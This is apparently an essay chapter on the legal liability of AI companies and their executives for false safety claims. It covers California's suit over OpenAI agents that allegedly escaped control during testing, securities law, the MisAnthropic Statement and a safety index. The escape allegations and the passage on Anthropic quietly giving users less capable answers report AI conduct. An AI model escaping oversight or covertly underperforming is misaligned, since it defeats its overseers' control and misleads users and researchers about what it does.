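California has used much older laws to sue OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack. The California Attorney General's *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026) announced a subpoena at the end of September, and the state sued on 16 November. The title page of the Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws.

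California alleges that OpenAI assured the public it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight, but ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped. The state also alleges that OpenAI admitted losing control of agents more than 80 times during testing, and that the company answered subpoenas with little more than public information and redacted messages. In The Straits Times' *California sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack* (2026), an OpenAI spokesman replied that the company had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to understand the problem. He said the suit singled out OpenAI for a challenge that every major AI lab had identified.

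The unfair competition law may cost companies more than SB 53. It allows penalties of up to $2,500 per violation, and courts can count each misleading communication separately. In 2022 a California appeal court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic mesh, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 communications.

California Attorney General Rob Bonta was unclear about whether individuals should answer as well as companies. In *California AG Accuses OpenAI of Misleading and Endangering the Public*, Wells (2026) quoted him as saying both that "OpenAI is responsible" and that "the people who create and operate these machines" must accept responsibility. His suit names two OpenAI entities and 100 unknown defendants, a common practice that lets a plaintiff add people later. Four days earlier, several advocacy groups had sued Anthropic, Google,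 Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX under the same law. Their complaint, Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026), names no individuals either.

Florida, by contrast, has sued Altman as well as OpenAI. The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026), filed on 1 June, alleges that the defendants misrepresented ChatGPT as safe and reliable, and seeks to hold Altman personally liable for what it calls "reckless and willful conduct". American courts can generally hold an individual liable for a company's deceptive practices if he took part in them or could have controlled them. They often also require that he knew about the deception. Florida therefore alleges that Altman personally chose which ChatGPT features went into production.

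The Florida suit has ten counts, including fraudulent misrepresentation, and seeks up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026). It refers to two shootings whose alleged perpetrators reportedly asked ChatGPT questions while planning them. OpenAI told Action News Jax that its models had repeatedly encouraged both people to seek help, and that it had cooperated with the police. Private plaintiffs have also sued Altman personally. MLex's *OpenAI, Sam Altman face 7 new suits in CA state courts* (2025) reported seven cases on behalf of people allegedly harmed by chatbots.

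### What investors can sue over

The main federal rule against securities fraud, Rule 10b-5, makes it unlawful to "make" an untrue statement of material fact in connection with buying or selling securities. In *Janus Capital Group v. First Derivative Traders* (2011), an investment adviser had helped to write prospectuses for funds that were legally separate from it, and the Supreme Court had to decide who had made the statements in them. The court held, by five votes to four, that the maker of a statement is whoever has "ultimate authority" over it, including its content and whether to communicate it. The majority compared the adviser to a speechwriter, who drafts words for which the speaker takes the credit or blame.

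Under this test, a company makes the claims in its system cards, rather than the researcher who drafts the cards. A chief executive makes the claims in an essay published under his own name.

*Lorenzo v. SEC* (2019) limited this protection for people who pass on someone else's statements. Francis Lorenzo, an investment banker, emailed prospective investors that a company had $10 million in confirmed assets when he knew the company had written most of them off. His boss had supplied the text, so Lorenzo was not its maker. The court still held him liable, because knowingly sending a falsehood to investors can be fraud in itself. An employee who forwards a safety claim to investors knowing it is false can't use someone else's authorship as a defense.

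Many safety claims are opinions, and the court considered when opinions are misleading in *Omnicare v. Laborers District Council* (2015). A sincere opinion that turns out to be wrong is not an untrue statement of fact. But it can mislead if the company leaves out facts about how it reached the opinion, and those facts conflict with what a reasonable investor would assume. If a company writes "we believe our conduct is lawful", investors will assume that it didn't ignore its lawyers' advice to the contrary. The company need not report every doubt, and the court thought it could omit those of one junior lawyer if six senior colleagues had approved. The doubts on the hypothetical release board would be harder to justify omitting, because two of its three members thought the release unsafe.

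Courts also consider whether a claim is definite enough to test. Pao and colleagues describe an investor suit against General Motors, its self-driving subsidiary Cruise and several executives after a Cruise car dragged a pedestrian about 20 feet. The judge held that "fully driverless" was not actionable, because investors would have understood it to mean only that no safety driver sat in the car. "Level 4 autonomy" was actionable because an engineering standard defines it. By the same logic, "some of the strongest safeguards in the industry" is probably too vague to sue over, while a statement that a model falls below a defined danger threshold probably is not. Pao and colleagues therefore advise companies to prefer plain, nontechnical language that is harder to measure against a definition, which is sensible legal advice but would make safety claims less informative.

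### Who is liable for a prospectus

Section 11 of the Securities Act of 1933 is much stricter than Rule 10b-5. It covers the registration statement, the filing that contains the prospectus. The company must sign it, along with its chief executive, its chief financial and accounting officers and a majority of its directors. If it contains a materially false or misleading statement, buyers can sue the company, everyone who signed, every other director and the banks that sold the shares. Buyers need not prove that anyone lied. The company is liable even if it took care, but individuals can avoid liability by proving that they investigated reasonably and had good grounds to believe the statement.

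Suppose the false sentence about biological weapons safeguards also appears in a prospectus, and that it matters to investors.

| | SB 53 | Rule 10b-5 | Section 11 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company | Fine of up to $1 million | Liable if it knew or was reckless | Liable even if it was careful |
| Chief executive | No penalty | Liable if she knew or was reckless | Liable unless she investigated reasonably |
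| Outside director | No penalty | Liable only if he knew or was reckless | Liable unless he investigated reasonably |
| Communications officer | No penalty | Liable if he knowingly spread it | Not liable unless he signed |
| Safety evaluator who kept quiet | No penalty | Probably not liable | Not liable |

By Lepora and Goodin's formula, the evaluator was the most blameworthy of the three employees, yet she faces the least legal risk. Section 11 exposes the outside director to liability even if he has never heard of the weakness, because he has the authority to ask questions before the company raises money from the public.

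The sums are also very different. If the company sold 100 million shares at $100 and the price fell to $70 when the truth came out, buyers could claim up to $3 billion, minus any part of the fall that the defendants could show had other causes. California could collect at most $1 million for the same statement under SB 53.

Anthropic's 2026 filing shows how the law affects what a company writes. Under *Omnicare*, the company could probably have left out Evan Hubinger's estimate as one employee's opinion, but it acknowledged the concern among its staff. It also changed its statement that it "may imminently meet" the threshold for AI-accelerated research to say that it had done so, which was probably more important legally. Federal appeal courts have held that a company can mislead investors by describing a risk as possible when it has already happened. Courts applying Section 11 judge a registration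 statement as it stood when it took effect, so Anthropic had a strong reason to settle the wording before the sale. Forecasts also have less protection in a first share sale, because the statutory safe harbour for a listed company's later forecasts does not apply.

Public officials who wanted more than disclosure had little power to get it. Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO* reported that Mark Levine, New York City's comptroller, urged Anthropic to pause its IPO until it had resolved concerns about governance, safety and the pace of development. Levine wrote as a potential investor because he helps oversee the city's pension funds, but he couldn't stop the sale. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) can hold up a registration statement, but it reviews a company's disclosures, not the safety of its product. Shareholders may also have little power after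 the IPO. Law360's *Anthropic's 'Existential Risks' Warning Sets Stage For AI IPOs* noted a warning in the filing that they may find it hard to replace directors and managers.

The biggest gap in these rules is that only investors can sue, although a dangerous model could hurt anyone. In *Anthropic's IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI's risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complained that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to everyone else, and proposed a second prospectus for the public.

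### Tesla and Elon Musk

Lawsuits over Tesla's driver-assistance software have tested what happens when a chief executive personally makes a company's boldest safety claims. In 2016 Elon Musk said that two Tesla models could already drive autonomously more safely than a person. Walter Huang died in 2018 when his Tesla crashed with Autopilot on, and his family's lawyers wanted to question Musk about such statements. Tesla's lawyers replied that Musk could not remember the details and that recordings of famous people might be deepfakes. In 2023 Judge Evette Pennypacker tentatively ordered Musk to testify. She wrote that the deepfake argument would let people like him avoid responsibility for what they had said. Tesla settled the case in 2024.

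Investors did less well when they sued both Tesla and Musk for allegedly exaggerating how safe and capable the software was. Judge Araceli Martínez-Olguín dismissed their complaint in September 2024 but allowed them to amend it. She found that some statements concerned future plans and that the investors had not adequately shown that others were false when made.

People injured in crashes can sue the manufacturer without proving securities fraud. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla one-third responsible for a 2019 crash that killed Naibel Benavides Leon and badly injured her boyfriend. It ordered the company to pay about $243 million, including $200 million in punitive damages. The plaintiffs' lawyers had argued that Tesla and Musk, who was not a defendant, encouraged drivers to trust Autopilot too much. Tesla blamed the driver, who had been reaching for his phone with his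 foot on the accelerator, and said it would appeal.

In December 2025 a California administrative judge found that Tesla had misled consumers by using the names "Autopilot" and "Full Self-Driving Capability", and recommended suspending its licences. The state instead gave the company time to change its marketing. In each of these cases, what Musk said or approved could count against Tesla, but no ruling made him pay anything himself. As a large shareholder, he bears part of any loss to the company, though far less directly than a defendant would.

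### When executives face criminal charges

A person who knowingly lies to investors can go to prison. A jury convicted Elizabeth Holmes, who founded the blood-testing company Theranos, of defrauding investors about what its machines could do, and she was sentenced to more than 11 years. The jury acquitted her of defrauding patients, whose health depended on the tests.

In a few industries, prosecutors can convict an executive without proving that he knew about the violation. *United States v. Park* (1975) concerned John Park, the president of a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. Inspectors found rodents in its Baltimore warehouse and warned the company. Park left the problem to subordinates, and the inspectors found rodents again. The Supreme Court upheld his conviction, which carried a $250 fine, because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and had failed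 to do so. He could have avoided conviction only by showing that he was powerless to prevent the violation.

This rule, the responsible corporate officer doctrine, can apply to false safety claims. In 2007 the Purdue Frederick Company pleaded guilty to fraudulently marketing the painkiller OxyContin as less addictive than other opioids. Three of its executives pleaded guilty to a lesser offence as responsible officers, without admitting they knew of the fraud. They agreed to pay a total of $34.5 million.

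The responsible corporate officer doctrine applies only where a statute makes the underlying violation a crime, as food and drug law does. SB 53 creates only civil penalties, so an AI executive whose company publishes a false system card faces much less legal risk than a drug company executive whose firm publishes a false label. A legislature could make such violations crimes, but the case for convicting people who did not know of a violation is weaker when the standards are unsettled, because an executive can inspect a warehouse for rodents more easily than she can establish what a model can do.

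### Whether personal liability changes conduct

Some of the best evidence on personal liability comes from nineteenth-century bankers. In "For Richer, for Poorer" (2021), Peter Koudijs, Laura Salisbury and Gurpal Sran studied banks in New England between 1867 and 1880. New laws had protected a wife's property from her husband's creditors, but only if the couple married after a certain date, so bankers in the same region could have different amounts to lose. Banks whose managers had married under the new laws borrowed more, broke lending rules more often and lost more capital in the depression of the 1870s. The effect was stronger where the wife had brought more wealth to the marriage. This suggests that people take fewer risks when their own money is at stake, although these were small banks whose managers could probably see most of the risks they were taking.

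Britain introduced its Senior Managers Regime for banks in 2016, after investigators of the financial crisis struggled to establish which executives had been responsible for what. Each senior manager now has a written statement of responsibilities. Regulators can penalise her if the bank breaks a rule in her area and they show that she failed to take reasonable steps to prevent it. An AI company could similarly make one executive responsible for the accuracy of its system cards.

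In a 2020 evaluation by the Bank of England's Prudential Regulation Authority, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime had a positive effect on individual behaviour. That is weak evidence, since the firms were answering their own regulator and the survey had no comparison group. Enforcement has also been rare. The closest case to a false safety claim involved Carlos Abarca, chief information officer of the bank TSB. In 2018 TSB moved its customers to a new computer system, which failed and left many unable to use their accounts. The regulator found that Abarca had not made sure the bank obtained adequate assurance that its main supplier was ready. It fined him £81,620 in 2023, after regulators had fined TSB £48.65 million.

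Abarca's fine was less than 0.2% of the bank's, but he had to pay it himself, because British rules forbid firms to pay such fines for their staff. Outside directors of American companies rarely pay anything. In "Outside Director Liability" (2006), Bernard Black, Brian Cheffins and Michael Klausner found only 13 cases in 25 years in which outside directors of public companies had paid damages or legal costs themselves. In other cases, insurers or the companies paid. The prospect of being sued under Section 11 may still make directors more careful, but their personal financial risk is smaller than its wording suggests.

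Personal liability also has drawbacks. Managers may spend time documenting precautions instead of taking them, and good candidates may refuse the job. In 2025 the British government proposed halving the regime's administrative burden. At AI companies, an executive who might have to pay for a known fault could also discourage staff from telling her about it. SB 53's quarterly reports would make that harder, because the staff's reports have to reach the board even if she objects.

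### Proposals for wider liability

Several proposals from 2026 would make companies answer for harm rather than for their statements. Slabe, who proposed the offence of failing to prevent serious harm, has some sympathy for going further in civil cases. The legal scholar Gabriel Weil argues for strict liability, under which developers would pay for damage their systems cause however careful they were, as the owners of wild animals do. A company's duty to compensate victims would then not depend on whether its safety claims were accurate, and it would no longer be tempted to defend a suit with flattering test results.

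In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo doubted that courts would impose strict liability under current law if they see AI as socially useful. Victims would then have to show negligence, which is difficult while nobody has settled which precautions are reasonable. Calo thought negligence law could still push companies towards better testing, as it has in computer security. Another law professor, Anat Lior, noted that courts can sometimes infer fault from what happened without examining the software, for example when a self-driving car runs a red light. She thought leading developers were often best placed to bear the main responsibility, but that companies hosting or deploying their models might deserve a share.

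Slabe rejects strict criminal liability. He argues that convicting careful companies along with negligent ones would weaken the condemnation a conviction is meant to express, and might deter useful work. He also objects to Mihailis Diamantis's proposal to treat an AI system's conduct as the company's own, much as the law already treats an employee's. Slabe argues that it would ignore the quality of the company's safeguards and require prosecutors to infer a guilty state of mind from a pattern of harmful behaviour.

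The British law that Slabe used as his model may suit false safety claims better than his own proposal does. Under the Economic Crime and Corporate Transparency Act 2023, a large organisation commits an offence if an employee commits fraud intending to benefit the organisation, unless it can prove that it had reasonable procedures to prevent fraud. A sales manager at an AI company who knowingly exaggerated a model's safeguards to win a British customer could expose the company to prosecution for this offence, which has been in force since September 2025. Prosecutors could also charge the manager with the fraud itself.

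## What public criticism of safety messaging achieves

A court can deal only with safety claims that a law covers, and it often takes years, whereas anyone can criticise a claim in public on the day it appears. Critics may hope to inform outsiders, for example by pointing out that a company has dropped a promise. They may want to set a standard, so that readers can compare a company's actions with those of a careful company. They may also want to penalise the company, for example through lost customers or an awkward hearing in Congress, or to change where people work and invest.

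Criticism that achieves one of these aims may not achieve another. A list of a company's dropped promises can help someone choose an employer even if it does the company no noticeable harm, while a protest can embarrass a company without telling anyone anything new.

Embarrassing a company can also lead it to promote itself more. In "Keeping Up Appearances" (2013), Mary-Hunter McDonnell and Brayden King studied 221 boycotts announced between 1990 and 2005. Companies made more public claims about their good works after a boycott began, and the increase was larger when the boycott attracted more press. If AI companies react the same way, criticism of their safety messaging will lead them to produce more of it.

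### The MisAnthropic Statement

On 18 November 2026, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, a group of critics published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS), a San Francisco nonprofit, organised it. CAIS had also published the 2023 statement on extinction risk that Amodei signed.

In a three-sentence statement, the signatories say that Anthropic is racing to be the first to build AI that can improve itself, even though it warns that such AI could escape human control and leave power in a few hands. They accuse the company of using "safety branding" to court investors, employees and the public while quietly weakening its pledges and lobbying for self-serving regulation. They conclude that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and urge readers to reject its "reckless attempt to amass power". In a preamble, they explain that they singled out Anthropic because,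 although its rivals are racing too, only Anthropic presents itself as an AI safety company and uses that reputation for commercial and political ends.

*'Not a safe AI company'* (Constantin, 2026) reports that CAIS made three charges when it announced the statement. One was that Anthropic warns about recursive self-improvement while pitching it to investors as a core advantage. These messages are compatible, since a technology can be both valuable and dangerous, and securities law requires a prospectus to cover the dangers. The charge therefore amounts to recklessness. If Anthropic believes its own warning, it needs a good reason to continue. The signatories did not discuss one possible reason, Amodei's claim that the company's presence makes its rivals more careful.

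CAIS also said that Anthropic had "quietly" weakened its Responsible Scaling Policy in February by dropping its unilateral commitments to pause. Anthropic did drop them, but "quietly" is a poor description of a change that the company announced and explained. An earlier CAIS newsletter, *Department of War, Anthropic, and National Security*, had described the change as part of a vicious cycle in which looser commitments speed up AI development, and faster development encourages companies to loosen their commitments further. That explanation partly blames the AI race, whereas the November statement blamed Anthropic.

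The remaining charge was that Anthropic had lobbied to weaken AI safety bills. Its record is mixed. In 2024 it asked California to narrow one such bill. After legislators amended the bill, Anthropic told the governor that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, but he vetoed it. A group affiliated with CAIS had co-sponsored the bill, so CAIS was not a neutral observer. Amodei cites Anthropic's support for California's current law as evidence that the company puts safety ahead of its own interests.

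### An unusual coalition

The signatories included AI safety researchers, open-source advocates, AI ethicists and accelerationists, who want AI built as fast as possible. Max Tegmark, who chairs the Future of Life Institute and has campaigned for a halt to superintelligence, signed alongside Guillaume Verdon, who founded an accelerationist movement under the pseudonym Beff Jezos. Others who signed included the psychologist Steven Pinker, the Nobel laureate Oliver Hart, the computer scientist Judea Pearl, three winners of the Fields Medal in mathematics, and a former prime minister of Nepal. Christopher Kutz, whose work on complicity bears on the duties of AI researchers, also signed.

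Dan Hendrycks, who directs CAIS, said that the signatories agreed on very little, but that all of them saw a danger in a company persuading itself that it serves "the greater good" by being dominant. The breadth of the list makes it hard to dismiss the statement as one faction's complaint, but it is weaker evidence that the charges are true. Most of the mathematicians and philosophers had no special access to Anthropic, so they presumably relied on public information. Some signatories had founded other AI companies, and Hendrycks has advised Elon Musk's xAI, a competitor of Anthropic.

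The coalition also agreed on less than the list suggests. The phrase "self-serving regulation" is broad enough that an accelerationist could sign because Anthropic asks for regulation, and Nate Soares because it doesn't ask for enough. A legislator who accepted every word would still not know whether the signatories wanted a stricter law or no law at all.

Hendrycks has also claimed that some sympathetic groups were afraid to sign. This is plausible even if Anthropic threatened nobody, since a small nonprofit might worry about losing the chance of donations from the company's staff or of access to its models. But a group might also have declined because it found the wording unfair. Outsiders can't tell these cases apart without knowing the groups' names, and frightened groups would not want theirs published. CAIS could have collected some evidence by allowing anonymous signatures, as the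 organisers of July's letter on pacing did, but it asked signatories for a full name.

Anthropic is not known to have replied directly, though it had answered similar criticism before. After Jacob Coxon resigned in September, the company pointed City AM to its tests for dangerous capabilities in cybersecurity and biology, and to its Responsible Scaling Policy. That answer does not address CAIS's complaint about the policy, which was about what Anthropic had removed from it.

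### What the statement has changed so far

The statement got attention. Combs (2026), in *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say*, covered it on the day it appeared and reported critics' view that the company had retreated on its promises about regulation. Frank (2026), in *Pünktlich zum Börsenstart*, put the number of signatories at about 430 by Thursday evening. Five days later it had passed 1,000, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public*. The statement reached more people who were willing to sign it, but this growth isn't evidence that anyone changed their mind, because most of the new signatories may have distrusted Anthropic already.

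The criticism did not visibly deter investors. Linford (2026), in *Anthropic's Nasdaq debut opens its books to public scrutiny*, reported that Anthropic raised more than $81 billion and that its shares closed their first day at $97.17, 17% above the offer price. The criticism may still have had an effect. First-day gains of this size are ordinary, and Jay Ritter, a finance professor who tracks share offerings, puts the average in the United States since 1980 at about 19%. If the statement had lowered the closing price by 2%, or about $35 billion for a company worth more than $1.7 trillion, the shares would otherwise have closed at about $99. Nobody can tell from a single day's trading whether $97 or $99 was the natural price.

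There was also too much other news to isolate the effect of the criticism. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that in the same week California proposed emergency shutdowns and independent monitors for AI labs, a member of Congress released a revised federal bill, and OpenAI published evidence that its own research was accelerating. Four senators filed a bill that would make listed companies disclose AI risks, but the criticism probably didn't prompt it, because congressional staff seldom draft a bill in two days. Twelve days after the statement, Amodei announced a delay to Anthropic's next training run, but nothing he wrote connects the two.

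Even a perfect measurement of the share price would have been weak evidence of whether investors believed the charges. Prices respond to news, and the statement contained no new facts. Prospective investors already had 93 pages of risk factors, including a warning about existential risk. An investor could also agree with the whole statement and still expect the company to make money.

A general weakness of criticism aimed at investors is that when some sell a company's shares in response, others buy them. Jonathan Berk and Jules van Binsbergen estimated in "The Impact of Impact Investing" (2021) that when socially minded investors sell, the company's cost of raising money changes too little to affect its decisions.

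Criticism aimed at recruits is more likely to work, because experienced AI researchers are harder to replace than shareholders. Vanessa Burbano found in "Social Responsibility Messages and Worker Wage Requirements" (2016) that people in online job markets asked for less pay after learning of an employer's social responsibility. A company that lost its reputation for safety might therefore have to pay more for the same staff or hire people who care less about the danger, and the latter would be bad for everyone.

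Only Anthropic could measure the statement's effect on its hiring, and even Anthropic might struggle. Suppose it makes 100 job offers a month and candidates normally accept 80. Chance alone would often move that figure by four or five, so recruiters might not notice if the statement persuaded five candidates to refuse in December.

### Samin's dossier and Ngo's objection

Mikhail Samin, who runs the AI Governance and Safety Institute, posted a dossier on Anthropic to the forum LessWrong in November 2025, a year before the MisAnthropic Statement, which he later signed. His dossier was much more detailed than the statement. He argued that the company was untrustworthy, and asked its staff to press for stronger governance or consider stopping work that makes AI more capable.

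The forum post *What could be more topical on the EAF* summarises some of Samin's allegations. He described Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust as weak, opaque and influenced by investors. He thought fundraising and competition drove decisions more than formal safety rules did. He also alleged that Anthropic gave up its concealed non-disparagement agreements only after the public had criticised OpenAI's. If he is right about the timing, public criticism of one company can lead another to change its practices.

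Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, agreed that the dossier contained evidence of "various shady things" and that somebody should collect it in one place, but he objected to how Samin presented it. He thought good criticism identifies a standard of behaviour and compares people or organisations with it. Calling Anthropic "untrustworthy" doesn't identify a standard, because readers cannot tell whether Samin means less trustworthy than other AI companies, than companies in general, or than Anthropic claims to be.

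Ngo's example was Samin's claim that Anthropic was as focused on commercialisation as OpenAI. The claim is superficially plausible because both companies sell products, but they might differ greatly in how many people, how much computing power or how much of their executives' time they devote to business rather than alignment research. Ngo could not tell whether Samin knew how the companies compared or was guessing. He would have preferred a few charges that Samin could fully support, with the conclusions kept separate. He also wanted critics to ask whether a leader had deceived people or had only changed his mind.

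Samin replied that some conclusions don't need much nuance. He wrote that a system can have many parts and "untrustworthy" can still describe the whole accurately. He said he had added interpretation on purpose, because Anthropic's employees might explain away each fact separately, and he wanted them to consider what sort of world would make all the facts likely together. He said he had held the dossier to journalistic standards, and offered to correct anything that treated Anthropic unfairly. He also complained that Ngo was judging the dossier partly by Samin's other posts.

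Samin is right that many small pieces of evidence can add up. Suppose each of ten incidents is 1.5 times as likely at an untrustworthy company as at a trustworthy one. Each incident alone would be weak evidence, but if the ten are independent, together they favour the view that the company is untrustworthy by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58 to 1. This calculation holds only if the critic collected the incidents fairly. If Samin had searched for bad incidents and left out ten in which Anthropic behaved well, the omitted incidents could have made an equally strong case for Anthropic. Comparing Anthropic fairly with OpenAI or Google would also require a similar search at those companies.

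Ngo admitted that his demands made criticism harder, because a critic who expects to be cross-examined may decide not to write. He also thought that his community had tended in the past to trust AI companies too readily. In connection with another dispute, he disclosed that about two thirds of his wealth was in OpenAI shares.

Samin's dossier was good at informing outsiders. A job candidate could read it, check the sources and ask Anthropic about them, even if she ignored the title. It was less useful for setting a standard. Soares, who posts as So8res, came closer to what Ngo wanted when he published his criticism on the day Anthropic's shares began trading. He measured the company against its leaders' stated worldview and described what they might do if they lived up to it. That makes it hard for them to call his standard unfair, though they can still dispute his account of their conduct.

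### Grading the companies

The phrase "not a safe AI company" has the same problem as "untrustworthy". In July, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including tests for dangerous capabilities and protection for whistleblowers. By that comparison, Anthropic is the safest leading AI company but still isn't very safe.

The institute's staff gathered evidence up to 3 June, mostly from published documents and news reports. They also sent the companies a 35-question survey. Seven experts then graded the areas they knew best, on an American scale from A+ to F, and could weight the indicators as they liked. The institute averaged their grades in each area, then averaged the six areas to get an overall score.

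| Company | Overall score | Overall grade | Safety frameworks | Existential safety | Answered the survey |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | C+ | B- | D+ | Yes |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | C | C+ | D+ | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | C | C | D | Yes |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | C- | F | Yes |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D- | D- | F | Yes |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D- | D- | F | No |
| xAI | 0.65 | F | D | F | No |
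| DeepSeek | 0.47 | F | F | F | No |
| Mistral | 0.33 | F | F | F | No |

The index meets most of Ngo's requirements. It lists its indicators, prints the evidence and applies the same questions to every company. It also gives each company specific recommendations, for example that Anthropic restore its commitment to pause and replace vague danger thresholds with numerical ones. A reporter could check next year whether Anthropic has done either.

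The letter grades are less precise than they look. On this scale a B- is worth 2.7 and a D- is worth 0.7, and the institute appears to round down. Anthropic therefore missed a B- by 0.04, and xAI missed a D- by 0.05 and failed. The institute also gives OpenAI's 2.28 as a C in the results table but a C+ in the text. The averages count all six areas equally, so they may not match a reader's priorities. A reader who cares only about human extinction would give Anthropic and OpenAI the same grade, a D+.

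The graders are also involved in the arguments they are judging. The index's indicators include whether a company endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, which the Future of Life Institute itself organised, and whether it answered the institute's survey. One of the seven experts, Sneha Revanur, founded Encode, which has been in a legal dispute with OpenAI. Another, David Krueger, signed the MisAnthropic Statement four months after the index appeared, as did the institute's chair and its president. Their signatures are consistent with the index, because a company can be the best of nine and still fall short. But companies with low grades have some reason to ask for a panel with more varied opinions.

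The institute also acknowledges that it can't verify what companies tell it. Poor practice and poor disclosure look alike from outside, so a company could improve its grade simply by publishing more. That would help other critics but wouldn't necessarily make the models safer.

Five companies answered the survey. xAI, which had answered before, did not, and it fell from fourth place to seventh. Meta rose from sixth to fourth after publishing a fuller safety framework. In 2025 the institute found that only OpenAI published its full whistleblowing policy, and by 2026 Anthropic did too. The index may have contributed to these improvements, but California's frontier AI law took effect in the same period and pushed companies in the same direction.

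Ratings in other industries have a mixed record. Aaron Chatterji and Michael Toffel reported in "How Firms Respond to Being Rated" (2010) that companies with poor environmental ratings later improved more than others, especially where improvement was cheap. Economists once credited hygiene grades in Los Angeles restaurant windows with a 20% fall in hospital admissions for food poisoning, but Daniel Ho, Zoe Ashwood and Cassandra Handan-Nader re-examined the data in 2019 and attributed the fall to the end of a salmonella outbreak. Researchers can more easily show that companies act to improve their grades than that grades reduce harm.

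### When a company backs down

Some criticism gets quick results. In June 2026, after critics objected, Anthropic changed its practice of giving users less capable service on some requests without telling them. Users who don't know about such a downgrade will take the poor answer for the model's best, and a researcher testing the model may publish false results. A company may still have good reasons to limit what its model does with a dangerous request, and even to do so secretly, since an open refusal helps an attacker learn where the limits are. But the change was fairly easy to make, and few customers would dispute that a company should tell people what they are getting.

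The leaked draft of Anthropic's federal AI bill, which Politico published on 16 October, is a harder case. Three days later, in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, Hashim (2026) compared it with the FRONTIER Act, a bill already before Congress. He judged Anthropic's version much weaker and said it would arguably make it legally harder than it already was to stop the release of a dangerous model. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that by 20 October the company had said it would revise the draft.

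Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, said the draft turned ideas the company had been advocating for months into bill text. Only a few congressional offices had received it, and some of Amodei's newer proposals were not yet ready to be written as legislation. Mowshowitz answered that a company that circulates a bill is showing legislators what it wants, so an incomplete draft could still anchor the negotiations in the wrong place.

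This is better evidence that criticism works than anything that followed the MisAnthropic Statement. Anthropic responded to a particular complaint within four days, and Amodei later agreed that the company could have handled the bill better. These critics had the bill's full text, a rival bill to compare it with, and a chance to intervene before Congress had acted on it, advantages that critics of AI companies usually lack. But Anthropic has only promised to revise the draft, and it could keep that promise by changing just a few clauses.

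### OpenAI's subpoenas

Companies can also put pressure on their critics. In 2025 OpenAI used its court battle with Elon Musk to subpoena several nonprofits that had criticised it, including Encode and the Midas Project. Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, said a sheriff's deputy delivered a subpoena to his home while he was having dinner with his wife. He said OpenAI demanded his private messages with legislators, students and its former employees about SB 53. Tyler Johnston of the Midas Project said the company wanted to know which journalists, congressional offices and former staff his group had talked to about OpenAI's restructuring.

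Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode, which had filed a brief supporting Musk's side of the case, had not fully disclosed its funding. OpenAI wanted to know whether Musk was behind some of its critics. Calvin denied that Musk funded Encode.

OpenAI had a legitimate reason to ask who paid for a brief filed against it, but Calvin's messages to legislators about a California bill seem much less relevant to answering Musk's claims. Such a demand is a far greater burden for a small nonprofit than for OpenAI, since even refusing it takes a lawyer's time. Other critics may keep quiet to avoid the same trouble, and outsiders would then hear less criticism even if OpenAI's conduct had not improved.

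The most notable dissent came from Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, who wrote publicly that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his whole career by saying so. He warned that OpenAI should not become "a frightening power instead of a virtuous one". Achiam kept his job, and OpenAI later made him its chief futurist. His post probably did more to inform outsiders than another complaint from a nonprofit would have, because he had something to lose and no obvious reason to exaggerate.

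### Whether people judge companies as they judge persons

Critics must also choose whether to target a company or somebody in it. Psychologists have tested whether audiences treat the two alike by describing similar conduct to different participants and changing only who was responsible.

In "A Person–Organization Discontinuity in Contract Perception" (2013), Uriel Haran found that participants tended to see a broken contract as a moral transgression when an individual broke it, but were more inclined to see it as a legitimate business decision when an organisation did. The law treats the two in much the same way, so the difference came from the participants' perceptions.

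In "Corporations Are Cyborgs" (2015), Tage Rai and Daniel Diermeier started from the idea that people distinguish the ability to think and plan from the ability to feel. People readily believe that a company can plan, but doubt that it can feel. Accordingly, the researchers found that participants were angry at companies that did wrong but had little sympathy for companies that were victims.

Haran's participants judged organisations less harshly and Rai and Diermeier's did not. The reason may be that a broken contract can look like ordinary business in a way that a plain injury can't. If so, how people judge a company depends heavily on how its conduct is described. Readers may judge the change to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy more harshly if they see it as a broken promise, as its critics called it, than if they see it as a business decision, which Anthropic's word "revision" suggests.

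A company that says its rivals forced it to weaken a safeguard is asking for sympathy, which readers may find hard to give. They might accept the same explanation more readily from an executive who describes the pressure in her own words. That could help her give an honest account, but it could also win the company more forgiveness than its conduct deserves.

Both papers have limits as a guide to AI. Participants judged short descriptions of parties they had no stake in, whereas people who read about Anthropic may own its shares, use Claude every day or fear for their lives. The leading AI companies also have unusually famous chief executives, so many readers may think of Altman when they hear about OpenAI and take criticism of the company as criticism of him.

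## When it is fair to criticise a named person

Naming someone in public does a kind of harm that criticising a company does not. A company has a press office and can rewrite its policies. A person has a career, a family and a home address, and search engines may show the criticism beside her name for years. A critic who wants to name her therefore has to show more than that a safety claim was false. The argument needs five premises:

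1. The claim was false or misleading, or the company broke a promise.
2. This person helped to bring that about and could have acted differently.
3. She has no adequate excuse, such as reasonable ignorance.
4. The critic is in a position to blame her.
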